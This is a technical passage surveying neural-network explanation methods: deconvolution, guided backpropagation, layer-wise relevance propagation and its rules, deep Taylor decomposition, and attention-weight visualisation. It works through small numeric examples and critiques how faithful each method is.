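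Samek and colleagues demonstrate this with a network trained on MNIST digits that has no pooling layers. Its deconvolution map for the class "3" was the same for every image, even when the digit was slightly rotated, and so was its map for "9". Such a map shows average features of a class, which may not be present in the image. Because the method blocks negative signals, it also can't show what in a picture of a 3 is evidence against a 9. Samek and colleagues add that nothing normalises the signal between layers, so a few large values can dominate the heatmap, and that no formula relates the heatmap's values to the class score.

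Deconvolution's results also depend on the type of pooling. In *Stochastic Pooling for Regularization of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2013), deconvolution reproduced many of the image's edges in a network with max-pooling but nothing recognisable in one with average pooling, which does not select a single position.

Springenberg and colleagues ran into the problem because their network shrinks its grids by moving the filters two pixels at a time instead of pooling. Deconvolution without switches gave clear patterns for the first three layers and failed above them. They explain that a filter in a low layer responds to more or less one pattern, which can be seen from its weights without an image, whereas a filter in a high layer responds to many different-looking patterns that no single picture can represent. Guided backpropagation still gave sharp pictures for the high layers, because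 the forward mask makes the result depend on a particular image.

To compare the methods, they replaced the two-pixel steps with max-pooling after training, which gave them switches. Guided backpropagation worked equally well with and without the switches. Adding the pooling after training might have disadvantaged deconvolution, so they also tested a network trained with max-pooling, and guided backpropagation again looked cleaner. They made all the comparisons by eye.

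Other researchers took the sharpness as a sign of a good explanation. In *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues (2016) reported that guided backpropagation gives the sharpest pictures of the features important for classification. They also noticed, on two example images, that networks with lower error rates had more sharply focused maps. The method is still used to explain decisions. *Explainable Deep Learning-based Classification of Wolff-Parkinson-White Electrocardiographic Signals* (2025) uses it to measure how relevant each part of a heart recording is to a class score. These interpretations all assume that the map depends on the network's decision.

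### Recovering an image with random filters

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, examined that assumption in an untrained network. The network has one convolutional layer with ReLUs and a fully connected output layer, with all weights drawn at random from a normal distribution with mean zero. Nie and colleagues proved that, with enough filters, guided backpropagation approximately returns the input image, regardless of which class is being explained. The gradient and plain deconvolution return noise.

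One logit of this network is

f(x) = Σᵢⱼ Vᵢⱼ ReLU(wᵢ · yⱼ)

where yⱼ is the j-th patch of the image, wᵢ is the i-th filter and Vᵢⱼ is the output weight that connects filter i at patch j to the logit. For each patch, guided backpropagation adds up the filters that the patch activated, each multiplied by its output weight if that weight is positive and by zero otherwise. It then puts the sum back where the patch was.

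The forward mask makes these sums resemble the patches. A filter is active if its dot product with the patch is positive, so every active filter has a positive component along the patch, and these components add up. The perpendicular components point in opposite directions equally often and cancel. For the patch (3, 0), the filters (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) have dot products of 3, 3, −3 and −3. Only (1, 1) and (1, −1) are active, and they add up to (2, 0), a scaled copy of the patch. Without the mask, all four filters would be included and would add up to (0, 0).

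For normally distributed filters with standard deviation c, the average after masking is

E[w · 1(w · y > 0)] = (c/√(2π)) × y/‖y‖

or about 0.4c in the direction of the patch. The backward mask is needed because the output weights are positive and negative equally often. The gradient keeps both kinds, so it subtracts about as many filters as it adds, and the expected sum is zero. Deconvolution keeps only the positive output weights but includes inactive filters as well, and the average over all filters is zero. Only guided backpropagation avoids both cancellations. Another class has different random output weights, but their positive parts have the same average, so the class makes almost no difference to the map.

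The formula divides each patch by its length ‖y‖, so the patches (2, 1) and (0.2, 0.1) are equally strong in the result. Nie and colleagues obtain the image itself by assuming that all patches have the same length and ignoring the image's borders. For a real photograph, the formula predicts a copy with flattened contrast.

The result also depends on averaging over many filters. The small network has only two active units at (2, 1), and there guided backpropagation still varies with the class, giving (4, −4) for the original score but (3, 1) for a class with the score a₁ + 2a₃. The number of filters required grows with their size. For filters that cover 3 by 3 pixels in three colours, Nie and colleagues estimate that at most about a thousand are needed to keep the error below 0.1. A fully connected unit takes in all 150,528 values of a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. In their experiment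 with a photograph of a tabby cat, guided backpropagation produced a recognisable cat from a random convolutional network with 256 filters, but noise from a fully connected network with 4,096 hidden units. Even a fully connected network with 70,000 hidden units, tested on a smaller image, did worse than 64 convolutional filters.

Max-pooling makes deconvolution behave like guided backpropagation because the switches contain most of the forward mask. ReLU outputs are never negative, so the largest value in a pooling region belongs to an active unit unless every unit there is inactive. If a region contains 0, 4, 0 and 1, the switch sends the signal to the unit with 4. The match is imperfect because the active unit with 1 receives nothing, and in a region of zeros the switch points to an inactive unit. Nie and colleagues suggest that these mismatches cause the texture-like patterns in deconvolution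 maps. When they added max-pooling to the random network, its deconvolution map changed from noise to a recognisable cat.

The same averaging applies in a deep random network, because the signals that reach the first layer are again approximately independent random numbers with mean zero. Nie and colleagues confirmed this in a randomly weighted VGG-16, a 16-layer image network with max-pooling. Guided backpropagation and deconvolution both reproduced the photograph in fine detail, while the saliency map was noise.

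### How much carries over to trained networks

The assumption that filters point in all directions equally does not hold after training. Trained filters occupy only part of the space of possible patches, and a patch that activates none of them disappears from the map. Many first-layer filters detect edges, so smooth areas are likely to disappear first, and later layers remove more. Guided backpropagation therefore recovers only part of the image, and its maps resemble the output of a simple edge detector, except that they also leave out some of the background.

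The map of a trained network therefore depends on what the network has learned, but it may still be the same for every class. Nie and colleagues argue that it is, because the weights leading into two randomly chosen units of VGG-16's first fully connected layer had almost the same distribution. If all the units in that layer produce nearly the same map, choosing a different class only changes the proportions in which those maps are mixed. This argument is much weaker than the theorem, since two units can have the same distribution of weights but apply them to different inputs. The evidence that a trained network's map is the same for every class comes mainly from experiments.

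In one of these, they computed maps of the tabby cat for the trained VGG-16's highest logit and for several random logits. The saliency map changed greatly from one logit to another, while the guided backpropagation and deconvolution maps stayed almost the same. They repeated the comparison on 10,000 ImageNet images with two random logits each, and the average distance between an image's two maps was much larger for saliency maps than for the other methods.

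The large distance doesn't prove that saliency maps identify the evidence for each class. The distance was also large in the random VGG-16, whose logits are meaningless, because two samples of noise differ from each other too. The small distances are more informative, because a map that hardly changes with the class can't explain why the network preferred one class to another.

Nie and colleagues also made imperceptible changes to a photograph of a panda so that VGG-16 classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The guided backpropagation and deconvolution maps hardly changed, even though the predicted class did. The saliency map changed a lot, but faint noise can change gradients considerably even when the prediction stays the same.

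The most direct evidence comes from partly trained networks. A VGG-16 with trained weights up to the last group of convolutional layers and random weights after it could not classify anything, but its guided map looked almost the same as the fully trained network's. The map reflects which patches pass through the convolutional layers and hardly depends on how the later layers turn the remaining features into a class score. This helps to explain why guided backpropagation fails the weight randomisation test, which Sarpong and Commey class as an empirical finding, not a theorem. Among the convolutional layers, the early ones mattered most. Randomising only the first made the map blurry, while randomising only one in the last group left it clean and without background.

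ResNet-50 gave similar results with an added grid-like texture, which Nie and colleagues tentatively attribute to the network's skip connections. None of these experiments involved heart recordings, so they don't show that the maps in the electrocardiogram study are class-insensitive. Computing a second map for a different diagnosis would be an easy way to check.

### Information used in the decision

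Nie and colleagues conclude that guided backpropagation and deconvolution are in principle unrelated to the network's decisions. In *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) agree that such maps resemble the input, but they think a map shows the input information that the network used and should not be read as a score for each pixel.

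They measure resemblance by the cosine similarity between map and input, which is 1 if the two point in the same direction. On the small network at (2, 1), it is 0.08 for the gradient and 0.32 for guided backpropagation. Guided backpropagation raises the similarity by removing terms that point away from the activations of the layer below. Zheng and colleagues prove that several other methods do the same, including one of the LRP rules. Their version of the recovery theorem requires only that random filters be equally likely to point in any direction, not that they follow a normal distribution. In their tests, a non-normal distribution with this property gave about the same similarity as a normal one, while a distribution without it gave a lower one.

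A further theorem shows that in deeper networks, if the signal reaching a hidden layer resembles that layer's activations, the resulting map resembles the input more than it would with a random signal. The proof assumes that the weight vectors in a layer are perpendicular and equally long. This is nearly true of a VGG-16 with random weights but less true of a trained one, whose maps also resembled the input less. Random weights therefore preserve the resemblance, but other changes can destroy it. Setting most of the weights in the top layers to zero changed the maps far more than randomising those weights did.

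The maps leave out parts of the image, and this is the evidence that they show information the network used. In the trained VGG-16, the maps of a bird kept its outline and lost the leaves and branches around it. Zheng and colleagues also started backward passes from the activations of successively higher layers, and found that colour disappears in the low layers and background in the higher ones. They applied this method to a photograph of a loupe, a small magnifying glass, that a network had classified as a tub. As they moved up the layers, colour and background faded and a drain became prominent, which is a plausible reason for the mistake. Their account also fits the finding that such methods do well in removal tests, since the highlighted pixels feed many active units.

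Zheng and colleagues then rescaled the maps to the range of ordinary pixel values and fed them back into the network as images. They used guided backpropagation on an 18-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, the ten-class counterpart of CIFAR-100. The similarity score was

S = 1 − ‖v\*A\* − vA‖₁ / ‖vA‖₁

where vA lists the contributions of the last layer's features to the predicted class for the original image, v\*A\* lists them for the map, and ‖·‖₁ adds up absolute values. The scores formed two groups, and the network was more often right about the images in the higher group. For these images, the map evidently contains enough information to reproduce the decision. But an exact copy of the input would score 1, the highest possible value, so the test can't distinguish information that the network used from mere recovery of the image.

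Changing the class would be a better test of whether the map shows the information used for classification or recovers the image. In a photograph of a dog and a cat, the information used for "dog" should differ from that used for "cat", whereas recovery would produce the same picture for both. Zheng and colleagues vary the weights, the starting layer and the images, but not the class, and the VGG-16 comparison across logits suggests that the map would barely change. They could reply that all classes draw on the same convolutional features, so the map shows what information reaches the classifier. The disappearing leaves and branches support this claim, but what the network retains from an image does not explain why it predicts a particular class.

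Comparing networks would test even this narrower claim. One network could learn to name the animal in a set of photographs, and another the landscape. If the maps show the information each network uses, they should differ between the two, but if they mostly recover edges, they should look alike. Zheng and colleagues come close to such a test with backdoored networks, which are trained to choose a particular class whenever the image contains a planted trigger. The maps highlighted the triggers. Showing the same images to a network without a backdoor would reveal whether the trigger stands out because the backdoored network relies on it or only because it is conspicuous.

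## Layer-wise relevance propagation and signed shares of the score

Bach and colleagues designed layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) so that the numbers in the heatmap add up to the class score. LRP treats the output score as a quantity of "relevance" and divides it among the units of each lower layer in turn until it reaches the pixels. The numbers in a deconvolution or guided backpropagation map have no fixed relation to the class score.

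### Conservation and proportional shares

Conservation is the requirement that the relevance in every layer add up to the class score f(x):

f(x) = … = Σⱼ Rⱼ = Σᵢ Rᵢ = …

where j runs over the units of one layer and i over those of the layer below. This isn't enough to produce a sensible heatmap. Suppose a score of 1 is the sum of two contributions, 6 and −5. Dividing the score in proportion to their absolute values gives 6/11 and 5/11, which conserves it but makes the second input look like evidence for the class. Bach and colleagues use a similar example to show that many divisions satisfy conservation, and they define LRP as a set of constraints, not as a single algorithm.

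Their basic rule follows the forward pass. If unit i contributed zᵢⱼ = aᵢwᵢⱼ to the sum in unit j, it receives the same fraction of unit j's relevance:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) Rⱼ

In the small network at (2, 1), the score 4a₁ + 3a₂ − a₃ = 1 is the sum of 4, 0 and −3, which are the relevances of the three hidden units. Unit a₁ received 2 from x₁ and −1 from x₂, which add up to 1, so it passes 4 × 2 = 8 to x₁ and 4 × (−1) = −4 to x₂. Unit a₃ received 2 from x₁ and 1 from x₂, so it divides its relevance of −3 into −2 and −1. The relevance of x₁ is therefore 8 − 2 = 6 and that of x₂ is −4 − 1 = −5, which add up to the score of 1.

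A bias complicates this because it contributes to a unit's sum but isn't an input. Suppose an input contributes 3, the bias is −1, and the unit's relevance equals its output of 2. If the denominator includes the bias, the input receives 3 and the bias absorbs −1, so the inputs' relevance no longer adds up to the score. If the denominator leaves out the bias, the input receives 2 and conservation holds.

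### Why the basic rule equals gradient × input

The result (6, −5) equals gradient × input. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues prove in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) that this equality holds for every network whose only non-linearities are ReLUs.

The proof works backwards from the output. Let gⱼ be the derivative of the class score with respect to the activation aⱼ, and suppose that Rⱼ = aⱼgⱼ for every unit in some layer. This is true at the output, where the relevance is the score itself and the derivative is 1. If zⱼ is the sum in unit j before the ReLU, the basic rule gives the layer below

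Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) aⱼgⱼ = aᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ (aⱼ/zⱼ) gⱼ

The ratio aⱼ/zⱼ is 1 for an active ReLU, where aⱼ = zⱼ, and 0 for an inactive one. These are also the values of the ReLU's derivative, so the sum on the right is the chain rule for gᵢ, and Rᵢ = aᵢgᵢ. Repeating this step down to the pixels gives each pixel's value times the score's derivative with respect to that pixel. This also holds for a network with biases if zⱼ includes them, but the products may then not add up to the score.

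With other non-linearities, LRP replaces the slope with the ratio of output to input. For tanh, which passes through zero, the ratio is the average slope between 0 and z. A sigmoid outputs about 0.5 when z is near zero, so at z = 0.01 the ratio is about 50 while the slope is 0.25. Ancona and colleagues found that LRP failed to produce meaningful heatmaps for networks with sigmoids.

Bach and colleagues count it as an advantage that LRP doesn't use gradients, since a rule based on contributions also works for units that have no derivative. But in a ReLU network the basic rule is identical to gradient × input, so it has all the same weaknesses, including noise in deep networks and a score of 0 for every pixel with the value 0. Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019), who include several of LRP's inventors, accept this equivalence in *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions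 with LRP*. They attribute the basic rule's overly complex maps to shattered gradients and argue that LRP should use other rules.

### Rules for cancellation and for positive evidence

The ε rule adds a small constant to the denominator, with the same sign as the denominator:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ zᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε·sign(zⱼ)) × Rⱼ

The constant ε keeps shares from exploding when contributions nearly cancel. If a unit with a relevance of 1 received contributions of 1 and −0.99, the basic rule would pass on 100 and −99. With ε = 0.1, it passes on about 9.1 and −9, and the remaining 0.9 is lost. The constant also filters noise. With ε = 0.1, a unit whose contributions sum to 10 passes on 99% of its relevance, but a unit whose contributions sum to 0.01 passes on only 9%. In a ReLU network that uses the basic rule throughout, shares don't explode even without ε, because a unit's relevance shrinks along with its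 activation. They can explode with other non-linearities or when different layers use different rules.

The γ rule favours positive contributions by replacing each weight w with w + γ·max(0, w) in both the numerator and the denominator. With γ = 0 it is the basic rule, and as γ grows it approaches the z-plus rule, which passes relevance only along positive contributions.

The αβ rule treats positive and negative contributions separately:

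Rᵢ = Σⱼ (α · zᵢⱼ⁺ / Σₖ zₖⱼ⁺ − β · zᵢⱼ⁻ / Σₖ zₖⱼ⁻) Rⱼ

Here zᵢⱼ⁺ is the contribution if it is positive, zᵢⱼ⁻ is the contribution if it is negative, and each is zero otherwise. The parameters satisfy α − β = 1, and the z-plus rule is the case α = 1, β = 0. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016) uses this convention. Bach and colleagues add the two terms instead and require α + β = 1, so α = 2, β = 1 here corresponds to α = 2, β = −1 in their paper.

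The rules give very different results for the same decision:

| Rule | Relevance of a₁, a₂, a₃ | Relevance of x₁, x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 4, 0, −3 | 6, −5 | 1 |
| ε = 1 | 2, 0, −1.5 | 1.25, −1.375 | −0.125 |
| γ = 1 | 1.6, 0, −0.6 | 1.73, −0.73 | 1 |
| z-plus | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| α = 2, β = 1 | 2, 0, −1 | 8/3, −8/3 | 0 |

The last row violates conservation although α − β = 1. Unit a₁ has one positive and one negative contribution, so it passes on 4 and −2, which add up to its relevance of 2. But both inputs contribute positively to a₃. The α part of the rule therefore passes on −2, twice the unit's relevance of −1, and there are no negative contributions through which the β part could return the excess. This reduces the total from 1 to 0. Using α = 1, β = 0 at a₃ would restore the sum. *Resilience of Bayesian Layer-Wise Explanations under Adversarial Attacks* (2021) says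 that conservation holds for any α and β with α − β = 1, but this is true only if every unit that passes on relevance has contributions of both signs.

Missing contributions also cause problems in practice. *Explainability Techniques for Graph Convolutional Networks* (2019) found that the αβ rule was unstable with nonzero β when the data and weights contained many zeros. One-hot encoding, which represents each category as a list of zeros with a single 1, commonly produces such data.

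Another difficulty is that the user's choice of α and β, rather than the network, largely determines how much negative relevance an αβ map contains. Suppose a unit with a relevance of 1 received contributions of 100 and −1. The basic rule passes on 1.01 and −0.01, which reflects how weak the opposing evidence was. With α = 2 and β = 1, the αβ rule passes on 2 and −1, and it would do the same if the contributions had been 100 and −99. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models* recommends this setting because it produces sharp, nice-looking heatmaps, but their appearance is not evidence that they are faithful.

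### Different rules at different depths

Early applications of LRP used one rule for the whole network. Kohlbrenner and colleagues illustrate the problem with a photograph of a cat and a dog, using LRP to explain a VGG-16's scores for "tiger cat" and "Bernese mountain dog". With the z-plus rule in every layer, the two maps highlighted much the same areas. Maps from this rule look less noisy than those from the basic rule, but it tends to assign relevance to whatever activates the network strongly, regardless of class. The basic rule, used throughout, didn't clearly separate the two animals either.

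A z-plus rule at the output also misassigns relevance when the class score is negative. If contributions of 2 and −3 produce a score of −1, the rule assigns the entire −1 to the first contribution, which was the only evidence for the class. The basic rule correctly assigns 2 and −3.

The usual remedy is a composite, which applies

- the ε rule or the basic rule in the fully connected layers near the output, where positive and negative contributions distinguish the classes,
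- the αβ rule, usually with α = 1 or 2, in the convolutional layers, where noise is the main problem, and
- the flat rule in the first layer, which divides a unit's relevance equally among all its inputs.

The flat rule ignores pixel values, so it can give relevance to a pixel whose value is zero. Applying it to more layers makes the heatmap coarser. On the small network, using the basic rule at the output and then z-plus at the hidden units gives the inputs shares of 2 and −1. The second input keeps the negative sign that z-plus alone had removed, and both shares are smaller in magnitude than the basic rule's 6 and −5.

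With a composite, the heatmaps for the cat and the dog highlighted different animals. Kohlbrenner and colleagues also measured what fraction of the positive relevance fell inside a box around the object, using 50,000 photographs from ImageNet and about 10,000 from Pascal VOC. The fraction was higher for composites than for uniform rules. This test assumes that the networks rely on the object. The researchers checked this by covering either the object or its surroundings with an average colour, and covering the object lowered the class score more. That supports the assumption on average, but if the network relies on the background in a particular image, an accurate heatmap would score poorly.

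Composites require choices that the theory doesn't settle. According to *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025), LRP's main drawback is that users must adjust the parameters, or mix the rules, to suit the dataset. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* uses ε = 1 in the fully connected layer and the αβ rule below it, while the software library Zennit offers a ready-made composite, EpsilonPlusFlat. A sensible precaution is to compare several rules on the same trained network, as *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs* (2026) does, so that any difference between the heatmaps must come from the rules.

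### Deep Taylor decomposition

Bach and colleagues also considered explaining a score by comparing the input with a nearby "root point" x₀ at which the score is zero. A first-order Taylor expansion gives each pixel the share (xᵢ − x₀ᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ, with the derivative taken at x₀. But good root points are hard to find for a whole network. The nearest one may look identical to the original image, which makes their difference useless as an explanation. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2015) avoids this by performing a separate expansion for each unit.

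For an active ReLU unit without a bias, the calculation is simple. Starting at the unit's input x, move in the direction −v until the weighted sum w·x reaches zero. Along the way, input i accounts for the fraction wᵢvᵢ / (w·v) of the unit's activation. Each choice of v leads to a different root point and a different LRP rule. *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2022) gives the directions behind several rules. For a₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) at (2, 1), where the activation is 1, they work out as follows:

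| Direction v | Root point | Shares of x₁, x₂ | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1), the input | (0, 0) | 2, −1 | Basic |
| (4, 1), the input with x₁ doubled because its weight is positive | (⅔, ⅔) | 4/3, −1/3 | γ = 1 |
| (2, 0), only the input with a positive weight | (1, 1) | 1, 0 | z-plus |
| (1, −1), the weights | (1.5, 1.5) | ½, ½ | w², which divides by squared weights |

As the table shows, the basic rule compares a unit's input with an all-zero input, whereas z-plus compares it with an input in which only the supporting evidence has been reduced. If the original input is non-negative, the z-plus comparison input is too. This suits hidden layers, since a ReLU can't output a negative number.

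However, the derivation is a weak justification because the choice of direction determines the shares. With v = (3, 2), the root point is (−1, −1) and the shares are 3 and −2. If no weight is zero, choosing a suitable direction can produce any shares that add up to the activation. Requiring the root point to be non-negative rules out (−1, −1) but allows all four points in the table.

Deep Taylor decomposition also assumes that a unit's relevance is its activation multiplied by a constant. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models* argues that this holds approximately from layer to layer, but the approximation fails badly in the small network. Under z-plus, a₁ receives the entire score as its relevance. At (2, 1), its activation and relevance are both 1. At (1.5, 1), its activation is 0.5 but its relevance is −0.5, so the constant would have to change from 1 to −1.

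Deep Taylor decomposition assumes that the input contains no evidence against the class, but Ancona and colleagues found that the score rose when they removed pixels with negative attributions. The theory also covers the αβ rule only for α = 1, β = 0, so it provided no derivation for the popular setting α = 2, β = 1.

### Backward attribution as a game

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026), which comes partly from the Berlin institute where several of LRP's inventors worked, derives the whole αβ family. It treats the backward pass as a game in which two players control a walk that starts at the class score and moves down through the network from unit to unit. A negative weight passes the turn to the other player, and the walk stops when it reaches an inactive unit. An input's attribution is the total weight of the walks that reach it on the first player's turn, minus the total weight of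 those that reach it on the second player's.

In the version of the game that produces the gradient, each walk contributes the product of the absolute weights along it. In the small network at (2, 1), the walk to x₁ through a₁ contributes 4 to the first player because it passes no negative weights. The walk through a₃ contributes 1 to the second player because it passes one negative weight. The derivative with respect to x₁ is therefore 4 − 1 = 3. Both walks to x₂ pass one negative weight, so the derivative with respect to x₂ is 0 − (4 + 1) = −5.

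In the second version, each player chooses randomly among the routes, and a "temperature" determines how strongly the player favours the best one. At a temperature of 1, the optimal strategy is to choose routes in proportion to their contributions, and the game reproduces the αβ rule for ReLU networks. Lower temperatures concentrate the walks on the strongest routes.

This gives a precise meaning to settings that deep Taylor decomposition couldn't derive. But *Playing the Network Backward* acknowledges that the games were chosen to recover the existing rules, so the match isn't independent evidence that the rules are faithful. Users also still have to choose α and β. More practically, researchers can change the game to obtain new rules. In tests on the vision transformer ViT-B/16, one such variant of the αβ rule located objects better than every competing method.

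### Reading positive and negative relevance

Samek and colleagues illustrate negative relevance by explaining an MNIST network's score for the class 9 on an image of a handwritten 3. The blank area at the upper left receives negative relevance because a 9 would have a stroke there to close its loop, while the blank area at the lower left receives positive relevance because a 9 has no stroke there either.

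The basic rule gives no relevance to pixels with a value of zero. Bach and colleagues therefore encoded white as −1 and black as 1, so that blank paper could receive relevance.

To check what the negative values meant, Bach and colleagues computed heatmaps for the class "8" on images of the digit 3 and inverted the pixels with the most negative relevance first. After enough inversions, the network classified the images as 8s. When they tried to turn 4s into 9s, the score for "9" rose only moderately. So the negative values did mark pixels that counted against the other class, although inverting them wasn't always enough to change the classification. Signs are less reliable in deeper networks. Ancona and colleagues report that LRP with the ε rule and the other gradient-based methods they tested predicted the sign of a pixel's effect poorly on Inception V3, a deep ImageNet network.

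As with gradient × input, a positive share doesn't imply that removing the input lowers the score. The shares also account for the difference between the score and zero, and zero may not be neutral. Bach and colleagues developed LRP for yes-or-no classifiers, where a score of zero means maximum uncertainty. Samek and colleagues acknowledge that in a network with many classes, the uncertain state probably has a positive score. Srinivas and Fleuret's objection to explaining a single logit also applies to LRP.

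Positive relevance outside the object can reveal what a classifier has learned from its data. In a photograph of a tabby cat, Bach and colleagues found positive relevance on the fur and also on the road surface, which had a similar colour and texture. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin et al., 2019) describes a more serious case. A classifier trained on Pascal VOC appeared to recognise horses well, but LRP placed much of the relevance on a copyright tag in the corner, which about a fifth of the horse photographs carried. Removing the tag stopped the classifier from recognising the horse, and pasting it onto a picture of a car made the classifier label the car a horse.

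The classifier in this case used Fisher vectors, an older way of summarising local image features, rather than a deep network. Bach and colleagues had also derived LRP rules for this kind of classifier. The heatmap suggested the hypothesis, and editing the images confirmed it. This heatmap would have scored poorly on a test based on how much relevance falls inside the box around the horse.

### Networks that compute the same function

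Implementation invariance, in Sarpong and Commey's definition, means that functionally equivalent models receive identical attributions. Sundararajan and colleagues object that LRP lacks this property. They compare two networks:

- f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))
- g = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The two networks produce the same output for every input. At (3, 1) both output 1, but LRP assigns the two inputs relevance scores of 1.5 and −0.5 in the first network and 2 and −1 in the second.

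The discrepancy comes from how the rule treats the bias of −1. In f, the last unit receives 3 and −1 as well as the bias, and leaving the bias out of the denominator divides the score in proportion to 3 and −1. In g, the bias has already reduced the 3 to 2. If the denominators include the bias, both networks give (3, −1), which is gradient × input and depends only on the function. The counterexample therefore doesn't apply to every version of the basic rule.

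The z-plus rule can assign different relevances to the inputs of two networks that compute the same function, even when neither network has biases. For non-negative inputs, ReLU(x₁) and ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₂) are the same function, and at (2, 1) both equal 2. In the first network, z-plus gives the whole score to x₁. In the second, it gives the whole score to the unit that computes x₁ + x₂, which divides it into 4/3 for x₁ and 2/3 for x₂. So x₂ receives a third of a score that doesn't depend on it. The basic rule gives (2, 0) in both cases.

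Defenders of LRP can reply that two networks that compute the same output in different ways should get different explanations. Bach and colleagues say that relevance should reflect the messages that units pass during classification, and *Playing the Network Backward* measures the distance between two networks' backward calculations separately from the distance between their heatmaps. The reply is reasonable if the aim is to explain the internal calculation. It's less convincing if a reader takes positive relevance for x₂ to mean that x₂ influenced the decision.

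### Layers that need a rule of their own

Batch normalisation makes this sensitivity a practical problem. A batch normalisation layer subtracts a mean μ from each unit's sum z, divides by a standard deviation s, multiplies by a learned scale c and adds a learned shift d. After training, all four are constants, so the layer can be merged with the one before it by replacing each weight w with wc/s and the bias b with (b − μ)c/s + d. The merged network computes the same function.

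Merging matters because c can be negative. Suppose two inputs contribute 1 and −3 to a convolution, which outputs −2, and batch normalisation multiplies this by −1 to give an activation of 2. The second input raised the activation. If a program applies z-plus to the convolution separately, it uses the contributions from before the change of sign and gives all the relevance to the first input, because only that contribution is positive. After merging, the contributions are −1 and 3, and z-plus gives all the relevance to the second input. Merging does not change how the network reaches its output, so in this case the difference between the heatmaps is an error.

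The rules of Bach and colleagues apply directly to any unit that sums terms, each depending on one input, and then applies a function to the sum. This includes convolutions and fully connected layers, with max-pooling as a limiting case. A skip connection also forms a sum, F(x) + x, where F(x) is the output of the block it bypasses. If F(x) = 3 and x = 1 at a unit with a relevance of 8, the basic rule assigns 6 to the block and 2 to the skip connection. Layers that do not fit this form need new rules, whereas saliency maps need none because the chain rule covers every differentiable layer.

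Products don't fit this scheme. If a unit multiplies 2 by 3, the result of 6 depends on both factors and can't be split into separate contributions. *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers* (Binder, Montavon and colleagues, 2016) had to extend LRP because these layers, then common in image networks, involve products. Ancona and colleagues note that recurrent networks with gates also need a special rule. Transformers multiply value vectors by attention weights that themselves depend on the input, so an LRP rule must specify how much relevance the weights receive. CP-LRP treats the weights as constants, while AttnLRP also passes relevance through them.

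## Attention visualisation and what attention weights leave out

Unlike saliency maps and LRP heatmaps, an attention map needs no backward pass. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) calls plotting attention weights the easiest and most popular way to interpret a model's decisions, but adds that equating attention with explanation is wrong. The weights show which positions a head reads from, but not how much that information matters to the answer.

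### From a table of weights to a heatmap

An attention head's weights form a square table with a row for each position it updates and a column for each position it reads from. Plotting the whole table shows the head's general pattern, such as a diagonal line for a head that always reads the previous token. A heatmap of the input shows one number per token, so it can display only one row. In a text generator, this is usually the last row, because the vector at the last position determines the next token. Many classifiers instead add a classification token to the input and base their decision on its final vector, so the heatmap shows that token's row. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels cut into patches of 16 by 16, the row contains 196 patch weights, which form a 14 by 14 grid.

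People often average the attention weights of a layer's heads into one map. If one head has weights of 0.9 and 0.1 on two tokens and another has 0.1 and 0.9, the average is 0.5 and 0.5, which matches neither head. Showing every head separately avoids this but can produce hundreds of maps.

Maps of the upper layers are harder to interpret because the vector at each position already contains information from other positions. Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether the missing verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", the verb has to agree with "key". The model was right 96% of the time, yet in their examples the classification token's attention was spread almost evenly over the words in every layer above the third. They suggest that the vectors at all positions may carry similar information in those layers. Attention to the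 position of "cabinets" in the fifth layer may therefore bring in information about "key".

### Weights and value vectors

A head multiplies each attention weight by a value vector, so the weight alone doesn't determine how much a token adds. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write the output of a head at position i as

yᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)

where αᵢⱼ is the attention weight and f(xⱼ) is the vector at position j after the head's value and output matrices have transformed it. They propose measuring the length of each term, ‖αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)‖, instead of the weight. Suppose a head gives two tokens weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and their transformed vectors have lengths of 0.1 and 3. The contributions have lengths of 0.09 and 0.3, so the token with a ninth of the other's weight contributes more than three times as much.

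Something similar happens in BERT, a language model with 12 layers of 12 heads. Earlier research found that BERT puts large weights on the separator token, which marks the end of a passage, but that changing these weights didn't affect its predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues ran BERT on 992 text samples from Wikipedia and found that the separator's transformed vectors tend to be short where its weights are large. The rank correlation between weight and length was −0.69, so the short vectors largely offset the large weights, and the separator contributes little. For ordinary words, the correlation was only −0.06.

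Rarer words also had longer vectors, with a rank correlation of 0.75 between rarity and length, while the correlation between rarity and attention weight was 0.06. BERT apparently limits the influence of frequent words through the length of their vectors, which a map of the attention weights can't show.

A vector's length doesn't fully measure its contribution. The vectors (3, 0) and (−3, 0) both have length 3 but add up to zero. A long vector may also point in a direction that has no effect on the class score.

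### Other omissions

Even with the value vectors included, an attention map leaves out much of the calculation between the input and the class score:

- The feed-forward layers transform each position's vector after attention and may amplify or erase what a head has just added.
- Later layers may make little use of the position that a head has updated.
- Softmax weights can't be negative, so evidence against a class looks the same as evidence for it.
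- The model computes its attention weights before it computes any class score, so the map is the same for every class.

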